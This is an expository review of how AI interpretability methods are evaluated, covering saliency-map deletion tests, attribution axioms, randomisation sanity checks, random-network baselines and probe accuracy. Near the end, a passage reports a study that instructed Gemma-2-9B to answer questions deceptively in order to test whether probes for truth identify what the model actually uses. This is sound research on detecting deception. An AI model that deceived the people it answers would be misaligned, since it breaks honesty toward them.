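Insertion rankings were much more stable in the same study, but this was because about 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training distribution. The study measured this by the images' distance from training images in the network's activations. Insertion starts with an image made entirely of replacement pixels, so it mostly rewards maps that quickly make the image resemble the training data. By contrast, about 80% of the deletion score came from images closer to the training data.

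Using a generative model to paint a realistic background over the removed pixels doesn't always solve this. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a husky by the snow around it. A faithful map marks the snow, but the generative model replaces it with more snow. Removing the dog also adds snow, which increases the evidence for "husky". Of the existing replacements they tested, those that removed more information also produced stranger images. They propose a replacement image optimised so that the network's second-to-last layer outputs zeros. It achieved a better trade-off between removing information and keeping images realistic, but it has to be computed separately for each model, and the optimiser may not find the best image.

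Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared replacements on a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They used three fixed intensities and attention masking, which excludes a patch from the transformer's computation instead of painting over it. These are some of the deletion scores on 116 test scans, where lower is better:

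| Map | Black | Image minimum | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the ranking depends on the replacement, but the top two methods differ by at most 0.010 and their confidence intervals overlap. The replacement has a larger effect on the gap between the methods and random maps. With black patches, the best method beats random by only 0.009, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the best methods beat random by 0.176. A hospital that tested only with black patches might conclude that none of these methods worked. The wider gap fits the view that attention masking is a cleaner test, but it doesn't prove that the resulting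 ranking is correct. The classifier was also only 57% accurate, so the results may not generalise to better models.

A more radical option is to train the model on incomplete inputs from the start. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs trained to fill in masked words, with anywhere from none to all of the text masked. They argue that masking a word therefore gives the model a kind of input it was trained on. This is a sensible solution to the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but it can't be used on a model that someone else has already trained differently.

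*EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) adds a faint copy of the saliency map to the image, instead of removing anything, and measures how much accuracy falls. Plain gradients performed best, but the test favours them because the gradient is by definition the direction in which a small enough step of a given size changes the output most.

### How consistent the scores are

Tomsett and colleagues borrowed checks that psychologists use to see whether different examiners and tests agree about the same person. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 and scored four attribution methods on 10,000 test images. As a control, they added an edge detector, which does not use the network.

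They computed AOPC twice, removing the most salient pixels first and then the least salient first. A faithful map should produce a large drop in confidence in the first case and a small one in the second. But the two versions ranked the methods in opposite orders, and the edge detector was among the best when the least salient pixels were removed first.

Tomsett and colleagues offer two reasons. First, an edge detector gives low scores to large areas of flat colour, and replacing these with the average colour removes little useful information. Second, the network was more than 99% confident on 59% of the images. Some attribution methods mark evidence against the predicted class, and removing that evidence should raise confidence, but on these images confidence could hardly rise. Those methods did worse than random on the full test set but better than random on the 1,600 images where confidence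 was 80% or lower.

Tomsett and colleagues also measured whether each metric ranks the methods consistently from image to image, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, and it fell to 0.22 when random colours replaced the average colour. When alpha is this low, a method's good average is weak evidence about its map for the next image, which is what matters to a doctor looking at one scan. The average itself can still be right, since an average over 10,000 images is precise and some methods may really suit some images better. They tested a single network and present their results as an illustration that such metrics can fail.

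### Disagreement as a choice of question

Tomsett and colleagues concluded that the metrics did not measure the same thing. Shanklin and colleagues would expect this, since they hold that how an explanation will be used must determine what it claims. They describe each metric by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to judge the model's response to each one, and how to combine those judgments.

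Comprehensiveness uses one altered input, the text without the chosen words, and measures the fall in probability. Infidelity uses many random changes to the input, scores each by squared error, and averages the scores. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight metrics in this form, as a set of altered inputs and a rule for scoring them, without changing how any metric ranks explanations. ROAR does not fit this form because it alters the model as well as the input.

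On this view, anyone who uses a metric has to show that the choices built into it suit their purpose. The test case is credit, where American lenders must tell a rejected applicant the "principal reasons" for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that compares the applicant's risk score with that of an approved reference applicant, divides the difference among factors such as credit history, and reports the factors with the largest shares.

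Suppose that a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 points to the risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the 4 points evenly between the first two factors, so a notice that lists two reasons names late payments and enquiries. But fixing either of the first two factors would lower the score by 4 points, more than fixing either factor named in the notice. If the record of credit use contained an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

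Testing one factor at a time has the opposite weakness. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, fixing only one changes nothing, so the test attributes the penalty to neither. Shanklin and colleagues don't settle which rule lenders should use, but they argue that the reference applicant should be close to the approval threshold, since the notice has to explain why the lender refused this application. The Wells Fargo illustration instead used a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each factor.

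This framework is most helpful for deciding what to measure. It does not remove the problem of strange inputs, so a well-justified metric can still give a misleading score.

### What the standard axioms guarantee

Some researchers try to avoid these difficulties by proving that a method satisfies desirable axioms, but this is a weak guarantee. Tomsett and colleagues note that a map giving every pixel the same score satisfies several proposed axioms without showing which pixels matter.

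*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger result about two common axioms. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its average output on some reference inputs. Linearity requires that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Two of the most popular methods, integrated gradients and SHAP, satisfy both axioms. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference input, and SHAP averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

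Suppose a loan model uses only income, the applicant's income is 1 and the reference income is 0. Completeness requires income's attribution to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0. In model A, the output rises steadily from 0 at an income of 0 to 1 at an income of 1, and keeps rising. In model B, it rises from 0 to 2 at an income of 0.5, falls to 1 at an income of 1 and keeps falling. Both models give income an attribution of 1, but a small raise improves the applicant's chances under model A and lowers them under model B.

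The theorem generalises this example. Suppose a user wants to know whether a model behaves in one specified way or another near a given input, such as rising or falling with income, and decides only from the attributions. Let sensitivity and specificity be the worst-case probabilities of a correct answer in the two cases. For any method that satisfies both axioms:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin flip scores exactly 1. The theorem assumes that the possible models include sufficiently flexible piecewise linear functions, as ordinary neural networks do, and that some reference inputs lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.

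This is a worst-case result, so attributions might still help with trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They varied one feature at a time, recorded the output, and checked whether attributions could predict the results. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, such as plain gradients, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image test was demanding because it treated each pixel as a separate feature, and attributions for whole regions might be more informative.

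These methods may still compute their attributions correctly, despite the theorem. For example, integrated gradients may correctly divide the difference in output between an input and a reference input among the features, and a user who wants that division can use it. The mistake is to read a positive attribution as a prediction that increasing the feature will increase the output.

Reliable answers are still possible in some cases. All the methods that Bilodeau and colleagues tested recover the behaviour of a linear model exactly, and plain gradients reliably detect sensitivity to small enough changes. For larger changes, one can run the model on many altered inputs, if there is a known limit on how quickly its output can change. Suppose the output can change no faster than the input, and the user wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 5% can move the output by 1%. By Bilodeau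 and colleagues' formula, five random queries detect such an effect with about 92% probability. But the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and a similar guarantee for ten pixels of a watermark takes roughly 20,000 queries.

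## Randomisation tests of explanation methods

A saliency map that explains what a network has learned should change if researchers erase that learning by replacing the network's weights with random numbers. If the recomputed map looks the same, the original was probably showing something about the image, not what the network learned in training.

### Randomising the weights or the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they computed maps for a trained network, then randomised its weights step by step from the output layer back to the input, recomputing the maps after each step. Their largest network, the ImageNet classifier Inception v3, took 17 steps. They also tried randomising one layer at a time while leaving the rest intact.

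For the second test, they shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. A network can only do this by memorising the labels, and its accuracy on new images is no better than chance. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They point out that if you assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random and the explanations didn't change, the explanations could not have been about the relationship between scans and diagnoses.

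They measured the similarity of two maps in four ways. Two used rank correlation, which measures whether the maps put the pixels in the same order, once with the signs of the attributions and once with absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps patch by patch, using the average, spread and covariance of the values. The fourth compares the directions of the edges in the two maps.

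Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero as it works back through the network, which makes the maps look cleaner. Its maps barely changed however many layers were randomised. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map.

Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after several steps of randomisation, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. If randomising the weights flips half of the signs but leaves the sizes alone, for example, the absolute values correlate perfectly while the signed values barely correlate. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about: Local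 Explanation Methods*, had raised this point about an early version of the work. In integrated gradients the sign separates evidence for a class from evidence against it, so the signed comparison, which the method passes, seems fairer.

The choice of measure matters for Grad-CAM too. On Inception v3, its SSIM scores were about as high as those of guided backpropagation, although Grad-CAM was reported to pass the test and guided backpropagation to fail it.

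### Why some maps resemble edge detectors

Adebayo and colleagues found that some saliency maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which does not use the network. They also found that the methods whose maps resembled it most were the ones that failed the randomisation tests.

They explain this with a tiny network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over an image, sets negative results to zero, and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel is then

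gradient = sum of the filter weights whose units are active

where the units are the nine filter positions that overlap the pixel. In a flat grey area, all nine units receive the same input, so they are either all active or all inactive. If the weights add up to 0.3, every pixel in the area gets a gradient of 0.3. Near an edge, only some of the units may be active, and the pixel gets the sum of just those weights. The edges therefore stand out in the map even if the weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only tentatively that the same thing happens in deeper networks.

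When a method multiplies the gradient by the input, the input alone can give the map its shape. In images of handwritten digits, the background pixels are zero, so their attributions are zero whatever the gradient is. The map is digit-shaped even when random numbers replace the gradient, and a viewer could easily conclude that the network had recognised the digit.

### When a map ought to stay the same

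The tests assume that a faithful map would change a lot under randomisation. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that this depends on the task. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a random network may respond mostly to the digit, just as a trained one does. Faithful maps of both networks should then highlight the digit, and their similarity is no evidence against the method.

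Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the trained and random networks should use different parts of the image. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digit images, then trained one network to identify the added shape and another to identify the digit. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the relevant object for each trained network, and its maps differed from those for a random network. So its maps can depend on the model. However, Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye, a practice Adebayo and colleagues had warned against. They also conclude that the revised test may be too weak to be much use, since both methods they compared pass it.

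*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber et al., 2022) shows that randomising a network's layers from the top down preserves much of the network's behaviour. For example, if the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake in an image, the upper layers can't either, whether they are trained or random. A faithful explanation map should therefore leave the lake blank in both cases.

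Large activations also tend to remain influential under random weights. Suppose two groups with the same number of activations feed into one unit, and every activation in the first group is at least five times as large as any in the second. By Binder and colleagues' formula, if the first group raises the unit's output, the chance that the second raises it by more is at most about 6%.

Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of such a network, its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes still correlated strongly with the original scores. The explanations barely changed, as they should when the scores stay so similar.

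These arguments show why a faithful map may keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are random. They are less convincing as a defence of guided backpropagation, because Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps hardly changed even when every layer was random.

### Noisy maps get good scores

SSIM, the standard measure of change, also favours noise. It includes the covariance between two maps, which is close to zero if they are unrelated noise. A method that produced fresh noise every time would therefore appear extremely sensitive to the weights. Binder and colleagues prove a version of this and point out that gradients in common deep networks resemble noise, which could explain why plain gradients do so well.

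A conflict between two kinds of test prompted their investigation. They blurred the regions that each map ranked highest in 1,000 ImageNet photographs and measured the fall in the network's confidence. Guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients, reversing the order from the randomisation test. As they acknowledge, blurring has the problems of any deletion test, so this result does not settle which order is correct.

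Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried to repair the test in two ways in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). The first was to average each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing maps, which removes much of the noise. The maps from gradient methods then changed less under randomisation, so part of their apparent sensitivity had been noise. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods narrowed only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

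The second repair drops the comparison between maps. It measures each map's entropy, which is higher when the attribution values are spread more evenly over their range, before and after randomising the whole network:

score = (entropy after − entropy before) ÷ entropy before

If the entropy rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the score is 0.25. The idea is that a random network's map should contain less information and so look more disordered. Guided backpropagation ranked above plain gradients on this score. But when Hedström and colleagues included random maps as a control, Grad-CAM and two other real methods ranked slightly below them in some settings.

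### What a failure or a pass means

Failing a randomisation test counts against a method meant to reflect learned weights, as long as the randomisation changed which parts of the input the network responds to. Failure matters less to someone who only wants to know what the architecture does to an image.

Passing shows that the map depends on the weights, but not that it describes their effect correctly. For example, a program that used the weights to seed a random number generator and printed the resulting noise as a saliency map would easily pass without explaining anything. Many unfaithful methods can pass, so a pass is weak evidence of faithfulness. Binder and colleagues accept the basic idea behind the tests but recommend using them only as a yes-or-no check, not to rank the methods that pass. That check may exclude very few methods, because the maps from every method that Hedström and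 colleagues tested, including guided backpropagation, changed to some degree when the weights were randomised.

Researchers can also modify a method so that it passes. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) does this for two methods by using the gradients for all labels, instead of only the chosen one, and setting some pixels to zero. The paper suggests the change may also improve the maps, but that needs separate evidence.

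Researchers still use the 2018 procedure to validate new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports both ordinary and rank correlation between maps before and after randomisation. Rank correlation fell more steeply when the final classification layer was randomised, so the maps look more sensitive to randomisation on that measure.

### The dead salmon and the random language model

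*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* extends the argument to methods for analysing a network's internals. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, in which Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) showed a dead salmon photographs of people and asked it what emotion they were feeling. They tested 8,064 voxels (small cubes of the scan) for a response to the photographs, and 16 were significant at a threshold of 0.001, including a cluster in the brain cavity.

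With that many tests, chance alone would produce about eight false positives on average, and they tend to cluster because neighbouring voxels are correlated. After standard corrections for the number of tests, none of the sixteen remained. Bennett and colleagues wanted to show how easily an uncorrected analysis could wrongly suggest that the salmon was thinking about the photographs.

The AI version uses BERT, an early language model, with all its weights set at random. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged each layer's activations over the words. They looked for correlations between the main patterns of variation in these averages and whether the review was positive. Many patterns were significant at the 0.05 threshold, which about one unrelated pattern in twenty will pass by chance. According to the paper, these correlations, like the salmon's, would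 not be expected to survive a correction for multiple tests.

Probes are a harder case because a probe can beat random guessing by a wide margin on a trained network and still do no better than it does on a network with random weights. Correcting for multiple tests won't reveal this, because the probe's accuracy isn't due to chance.

### Comparing a finding with random networks

The paper's remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on many random networks. If B is the number of random networks, the p-value is

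p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) ÷ (B + 1)

If three of 100 random networks match or beat the trained one, p is 4 ÷ 101, or about 0.04. Twenty networks are enough to get below 0.05 if none does as well as the trained one. The paper says that no dead salmon artefacts can remain after this test if the baseline randomises every weight. That is slightly too strong, because a threshold of 0.05 still lets through up to one in twenty false findings, and anyone who tests every layer has to correct for the number of tests.

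The researchers applied the test to three kinds of probe, with 100 random networks for each. On 1,000 film-review sentences, the first kind did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. BERT's advantage grew in the later layers, and the result doesn't prove that it learned nothing about sentiment. The second kind, probes for parts of speech, did better on the trained network than on the random ones only in the middle layers.

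The third experiment tested whether a small language model called Pythia-160M represents where places are. The researchers kept the model's learned embeddings, which are the numbers it assigns to each word before the first layer, and randomised the layers after them. The embeddings of place names predicted about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude, and still predicted about 38% after passing through the random layers. The trained model did clearly better by its final layers, which is good evidence that those layers add geographical information or at least make it easier to read.

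### What random networks preserve

The comparison with the salmon is misleading in one respect, because the salmon's scan contained only noise, whereas a random network's activations depend on its input. Different words produce different activations, and a probe can learn which ones belong to nouns. The limited claim that a probe can read parts of speech from a random network is therefore true. The paper acknowledges this and warns against concluding that the layers that failed its test lack this information.

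The same applies to saliency maps. The gradient of a random network correctly describes how that network responds to small changes in its input. If the gradient map outlines a bird, this may be because the network responds to edges. Adebayo and colleagues also note that such a map could tell us something about the architecture.

So the right baseline depends on the claim. The paper lists several, and they support different conclusions:

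| Baseline | What stays the same | What it suggests if the trained network scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise every weight | The architecture and the input | Training contributed to the finding |
| Randomise the layers after the embeddings | The learned embeddings as well | Later layers added something |
| Randomise one block of layers | The rest of the trained network | The finding depends on that block |
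| Rotate the activations at random | The information, but not which units carry it | The finding depends on particular units |
| Shuffle the labels | The activations | The activations are related to the labels |
| Use a partly trained network | Whatever the network learned early | Later training contributed |

An unsuitable baseline can make a test useless. A linear probe, which adds up weighted activations, can perform as well on rotated activations as on the originals, so rotation does not test it. Shuffling the labels would also fail to expose the random BERT if its activations carry some information about sentiment.

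Researchers have built similar baselines for other methods, including control tasks for probes, automatic descriptions of random transformers, SAEs with frozen random dictionaries, and alignment maps fitted to random models. Later sections discuss the results.

### Findings that random baselines cannot settle

Two incompatible explanations of a trained network may both beat every random baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons for this, one of which is that the data sometimes do not determine the explanation. For example, two probes could be equally accurate on a set of film reviews because one detects sentiment and the other detects genre, and comedies in the set happened to get better reviews. The paper recommends restricting the kinds of explanation allowed, for instance by limiting the probe's complexity. More varied reviews would also help.

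In other cases the network itself contains redundant mechanisms. The paper gives the example of a network whose input is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A common way to test whether A alone explains the behaviour is to set B to zero and see whether the output stays correct. It does, but the same is true of B alone. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple. Forcing one unit to 1 while the input is 0 does separate them:

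| | Output with input 0 and A forced to 1 | Output with input 0 and B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The actual network | 1 | 1 |
| Explanation: A alone | 1 | 0 |
| Explanation: B alone | 0 | 1 |
| Explanation: A and B | 1 | 1 |

Only the explanation that includes both units predicts both results. The researchers knew where the two pathways were in this example, but in a large network, backup pathways may become active only in some contexts. The paper treats finding interventions that separate them as an unsolved problem.

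## Probe accuracy

A probe can detect sentiment in a language model with random weights, so probe accuracy does not show what a model learned in training. Researchers still use accuracy to argue that a model's activations contain information about a property, that this information is easy to read out, and that the model uses it, but accuracy alone supports only the first claim.

### Training and scoring a linear probe

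Suppose researchers want to know whether a model represents parts of speech. They run it on sentences in which people have labelled every word, and record each word's activation h at one layer. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by a table of weights A and adds constants b, which gives one score for each possible label:

scores = A·h + b

A standard function then turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts A and b to raise the probability of the correct labels, while the model stays fixed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained a probe like this on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model. With 45 possible labels, the probe was 97.2% accurate on new sentences.

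If a probe can accurately predict parts of speech from a layer, the layer contains information about them, but so does the original text. Hewitt and Liang point out that if a layer preserves the whole sentence, a strong enough probe with enough training data could learn any task from it. Judged by how much information it contains, the best representation of a sentence would be the sentence itself, because processing cannot add information about it. Barez and colleagues warn that low probe accuracy doesn't show the information is absent, because a different probe might find it.

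### Control tasks

To measure how much a probe can learn by itself, Hewitt and Liang also give it a meaningless task. They assign each word in the vocabulary a random label and keep that label wherever the word appears, so "dog" might always count as a verb. Grammar is no help here. The probe has to identify each word from its activation and memorise the label. They then compute:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

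| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gains only 0.1 points on the real task and does almost as well on meaningless labels. Its high accuracy is therefore weak evidence about how ELMo represents grammar.

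Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe is more accurate on the first layer only because words are easier to identify there, and a word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech. This is plausible, but selectivity can't confirm it, because selectivity falls whenever a layer makes words easy to identify, whether or not the layer also represents grammar.

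*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task doesn't resemble language. The task gives each word one fixed label, as if "love" were always a noun or always a verb, so the best solution is pure memorisation. Selectivity is a reasonable check for memorisation, but a probe may take other shortcuts.

Researchers now also design controls for the specific shortcuts they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on activations from models' step-by-step reasoning to predict which activations will work in an activation patching experiment. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. To test for this, one control shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat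 this control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how easy a property is to read out. Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits a probe, followed by just enough bits to correct its predictions:

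code length = bits to describe the probe + sum of −log₂ p(correct label) over all words

If the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, sending that label takes about 0.01 bits. At a probability of 0.01, it takes 6.6 bits. A complicated probe may predict the labels well, but the sender also needs bits to describe the probe.

A second version, the online code, avoids sending the probe. The sender transmits a first block of t₁ labels without any compression. Both sides then train identical probes on the labels sent so far, use them to encode the next block, and repeat. With K possible labels:

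online code length = t₁ × log₂ K + sum of −log₂ p(correct label) over all later blocks

If there is a strong pattern, the probe finds it from few examples and the later blocks are cheap. The two versions gave similar results. These are the figures for the first version, using a probe with two hidden layers:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, parts of speech | Accuracy, random labels | Code length, parts of speech | Code length, random labels |
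|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word embeddings) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 kilobits | 267 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 kilobits | 470 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 kilobits | 612 kilobits |

On layer 1, the probe's accuracies are fairly close, at 97.5% for parts of speech and 91.9% for random labels, but the random labels require a code more than five times as long. On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random labels, and code length still distinguishes the two tasks. The training method also removes unneeded units from the probe. On layer 1, it left hidden layers of 55 and 35 units for parts of speech, and 272 and 260 for random labels.

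Code length usually separates trained networks from random ones too. One exception is coreference, the task of deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing, where the code length was 56.8 kilobits for the second layer of the trained ELMo and 54.3 kilobits for a version with random upper layers.

A short code is evidence that a property is easy to read out, but it doesn't rule out a shortcut in the data. If every false statement in a dataset ended with an exclamation mark, a probe for falsehood could rely on the punctuation and need very few bits.

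An easily readable property may also account for little of what a layer represents. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, trained probes on a speech model and recovered the speaker's identity with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sounds with 70.3%. They point out that these figures don't show which matters more to the model's representation. Their alternative reverses the probe. It predicts the activations from a list of known properties, then leaves one out:

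contribution = error without the property − error with all the properties

A property gets credit only for what the other properties cannot explain, which helps separate grammar from word identity. In the researchers' experiments, grammar and word identity each contributed independently. The researchers acknowledge that the method describes what the activations contain but cannot show what the model does with that information.

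### Properties the task never needed

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a network represents a property it doesn't need for its task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help. But when they probed one of these networks for tense on new sentences, the probe was 82.8% accurate, compared with 82.9% for the same network trained on an equal amount of ordinary data.

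Much of this information came from the networks' initial word embeddings. With random initial embeddings, accuracy fell to about 63% for both versions, still above the 50% expected from guessing. The rules for selecting sentences agreed with existing tense labels only 89% of the time, so some sentences in other tenses were probably included.

An artificial task avoids both problems. The network had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and Ravichander and colleagues inserted a "c" into a random half of the strings. The "c" had no bearing on the task, but probes could detect it well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of it, perhaps because they had less room for irrelevant information. These networks were simpler than modern language models, but the result shows that a network can encode something its task doesn't require.

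### Removing the property

If a model uses a property, removing it should damage the model's performance. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, made this into a test. They train a linear probe, remove the direction it found from the activations, and train another probe on what remains. They repeat this until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the commonest label. For a single direction w, the removal step is

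new h = h − (h·w ÷ ‖w‖²) × w

For example, if h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), the new activation is (0, 4). As a control, they remove the same number of random directions, because any large change to the activations may do damage.

They applied the test to the final layer of BERT, which predicted words with about 94% accuracy before any removal. Accuracy was this high because the words were visible in the input.

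| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad parts of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
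| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing part-of-speech information does far more damage to a model's predictions than removing random directions, which is good evidence that the model uses it. In some sentences, the model predicted "rotate", "say" and "final" in place of "and", "of" and "a". Probes easily find phrase boundaries, but removing that information does no harm to the predictions.

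Elazar and colleagues also conclude that grammatical relations are important for predicting words, but this result is much less convincing. BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions destroys nearly all the information in them, and removing 738 random directions lowers accuracy almost as much. When they repeated the test with the words hidden from BERT, both removals left the same accuracy, 4.67%.

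The procedure removes only information that a linear probe can find, and later layers sometimes recover that information. The procedure may also remove other properties that correlate with the target. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels back and retrained its output layer. Performance recovered for most properties, though not for grammatical relations.

Even when removing the property has no effect, the model may still use it. Barez and colleagues note that a redundant copy elsewhere could preserve the behaviour, as in the earlier example of a network with two units that each copied the input.

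### What the probe weights and what changes the answer

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined which parts of a probe's direction affect behaviour. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model from Google, to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They took an existing method for finding a "truth" direction, which separated true statements from false ones at layer 20 with an AUROC of 0.98. They then used an SAE to split that layer's activations into 16,384 latents, and ranked the latents in two ways:

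probe alignment = |w·d|

output sensitivity = average of |∂M/∂f|

Here w is the probe's direction, d is the latent's direction and f is how active the latent is. M is the model's score for answering "True" minus its score for "False", so the second quantity measures how much a small change in the latent would shift the answer.

The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.10. They shared 2 of their top 16 latents and 22 of their top 200, and the overlap ranged from 11% to 14% depending on the cut-off. This is small but well above chance, which would give about 2 shared latents in the top 200.

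Tiwari and colleagues then removed sets of latents and counted how often the model's answer changed. Each set had 16 latents:

| What they removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| Latents contributing most to the probe's output, given how active they are | 17.6% |
| Latents high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Latents most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Latents the output is most sensitive to | 5.4% |
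| Random latents | 0.8% |

Removing 54 latents from the top of both rankings changed 27% of answers. Removing latents that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6% of answers, although it shifted the probe's reading more.

Removing the probe's direction changed nearly a fifth of the answers, so the model uses at least some of the information the probe detects. But the latents with the largest probe weights may not be the ones the model relies on, because a latent can align closely with the probe and hardly ever be active. The sensitivity ranking did no better by itself, so the low overlap reflects disagreement between two imperfect rankings.

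When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the latents on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap also narrowed, to 12.2% for shared latents against 8.5% for probe-only ones. In one run of 800 statements, the model initially answered "True" to 710, and 86 of the 90 answers that changed went from "True" to "False". The shared latents might therefore partly carry a general tendency to say "True" that is not specific to deception. The study also covers only one model and one layer.

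The main analysis excluded a second type of probe because its weights were too unstable. Its training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% as the penalty on large weights varied, but the 30 latents it weighted most changed substantially. At the strongest penalty, their intersection over union with the original 30 was only 0.07. Inspecting the weights of equally accurate probes can therefore lead to quite different conclusions about what the probes rely on.

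### Learning the format instead of the concept

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, meant to test deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning respectively (abduction means choosing the best explanation for some observations). A linear probe on Qwen3-14B, a language model from Alibaba, identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But each benchmark had its own vocabulary and style, and the abductive questions had two answer options while the others had four, so the probe may have detected these differences rather than the type of reasoning.

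Sahoo and colleagues removed whatever they could predict from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell from 100% to about 33.5%, against 33.3% for guessing. They conclude that the probe had detected only the format. However, the benchmark and the reasoning type are the same label in this dataset, so removing one removes the other, and a probe that detected reasoning would also have fallen to chance. The experiment shows only that the 100% score is uninformative. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need questions of each reasoning type in the same format and on the same topics.

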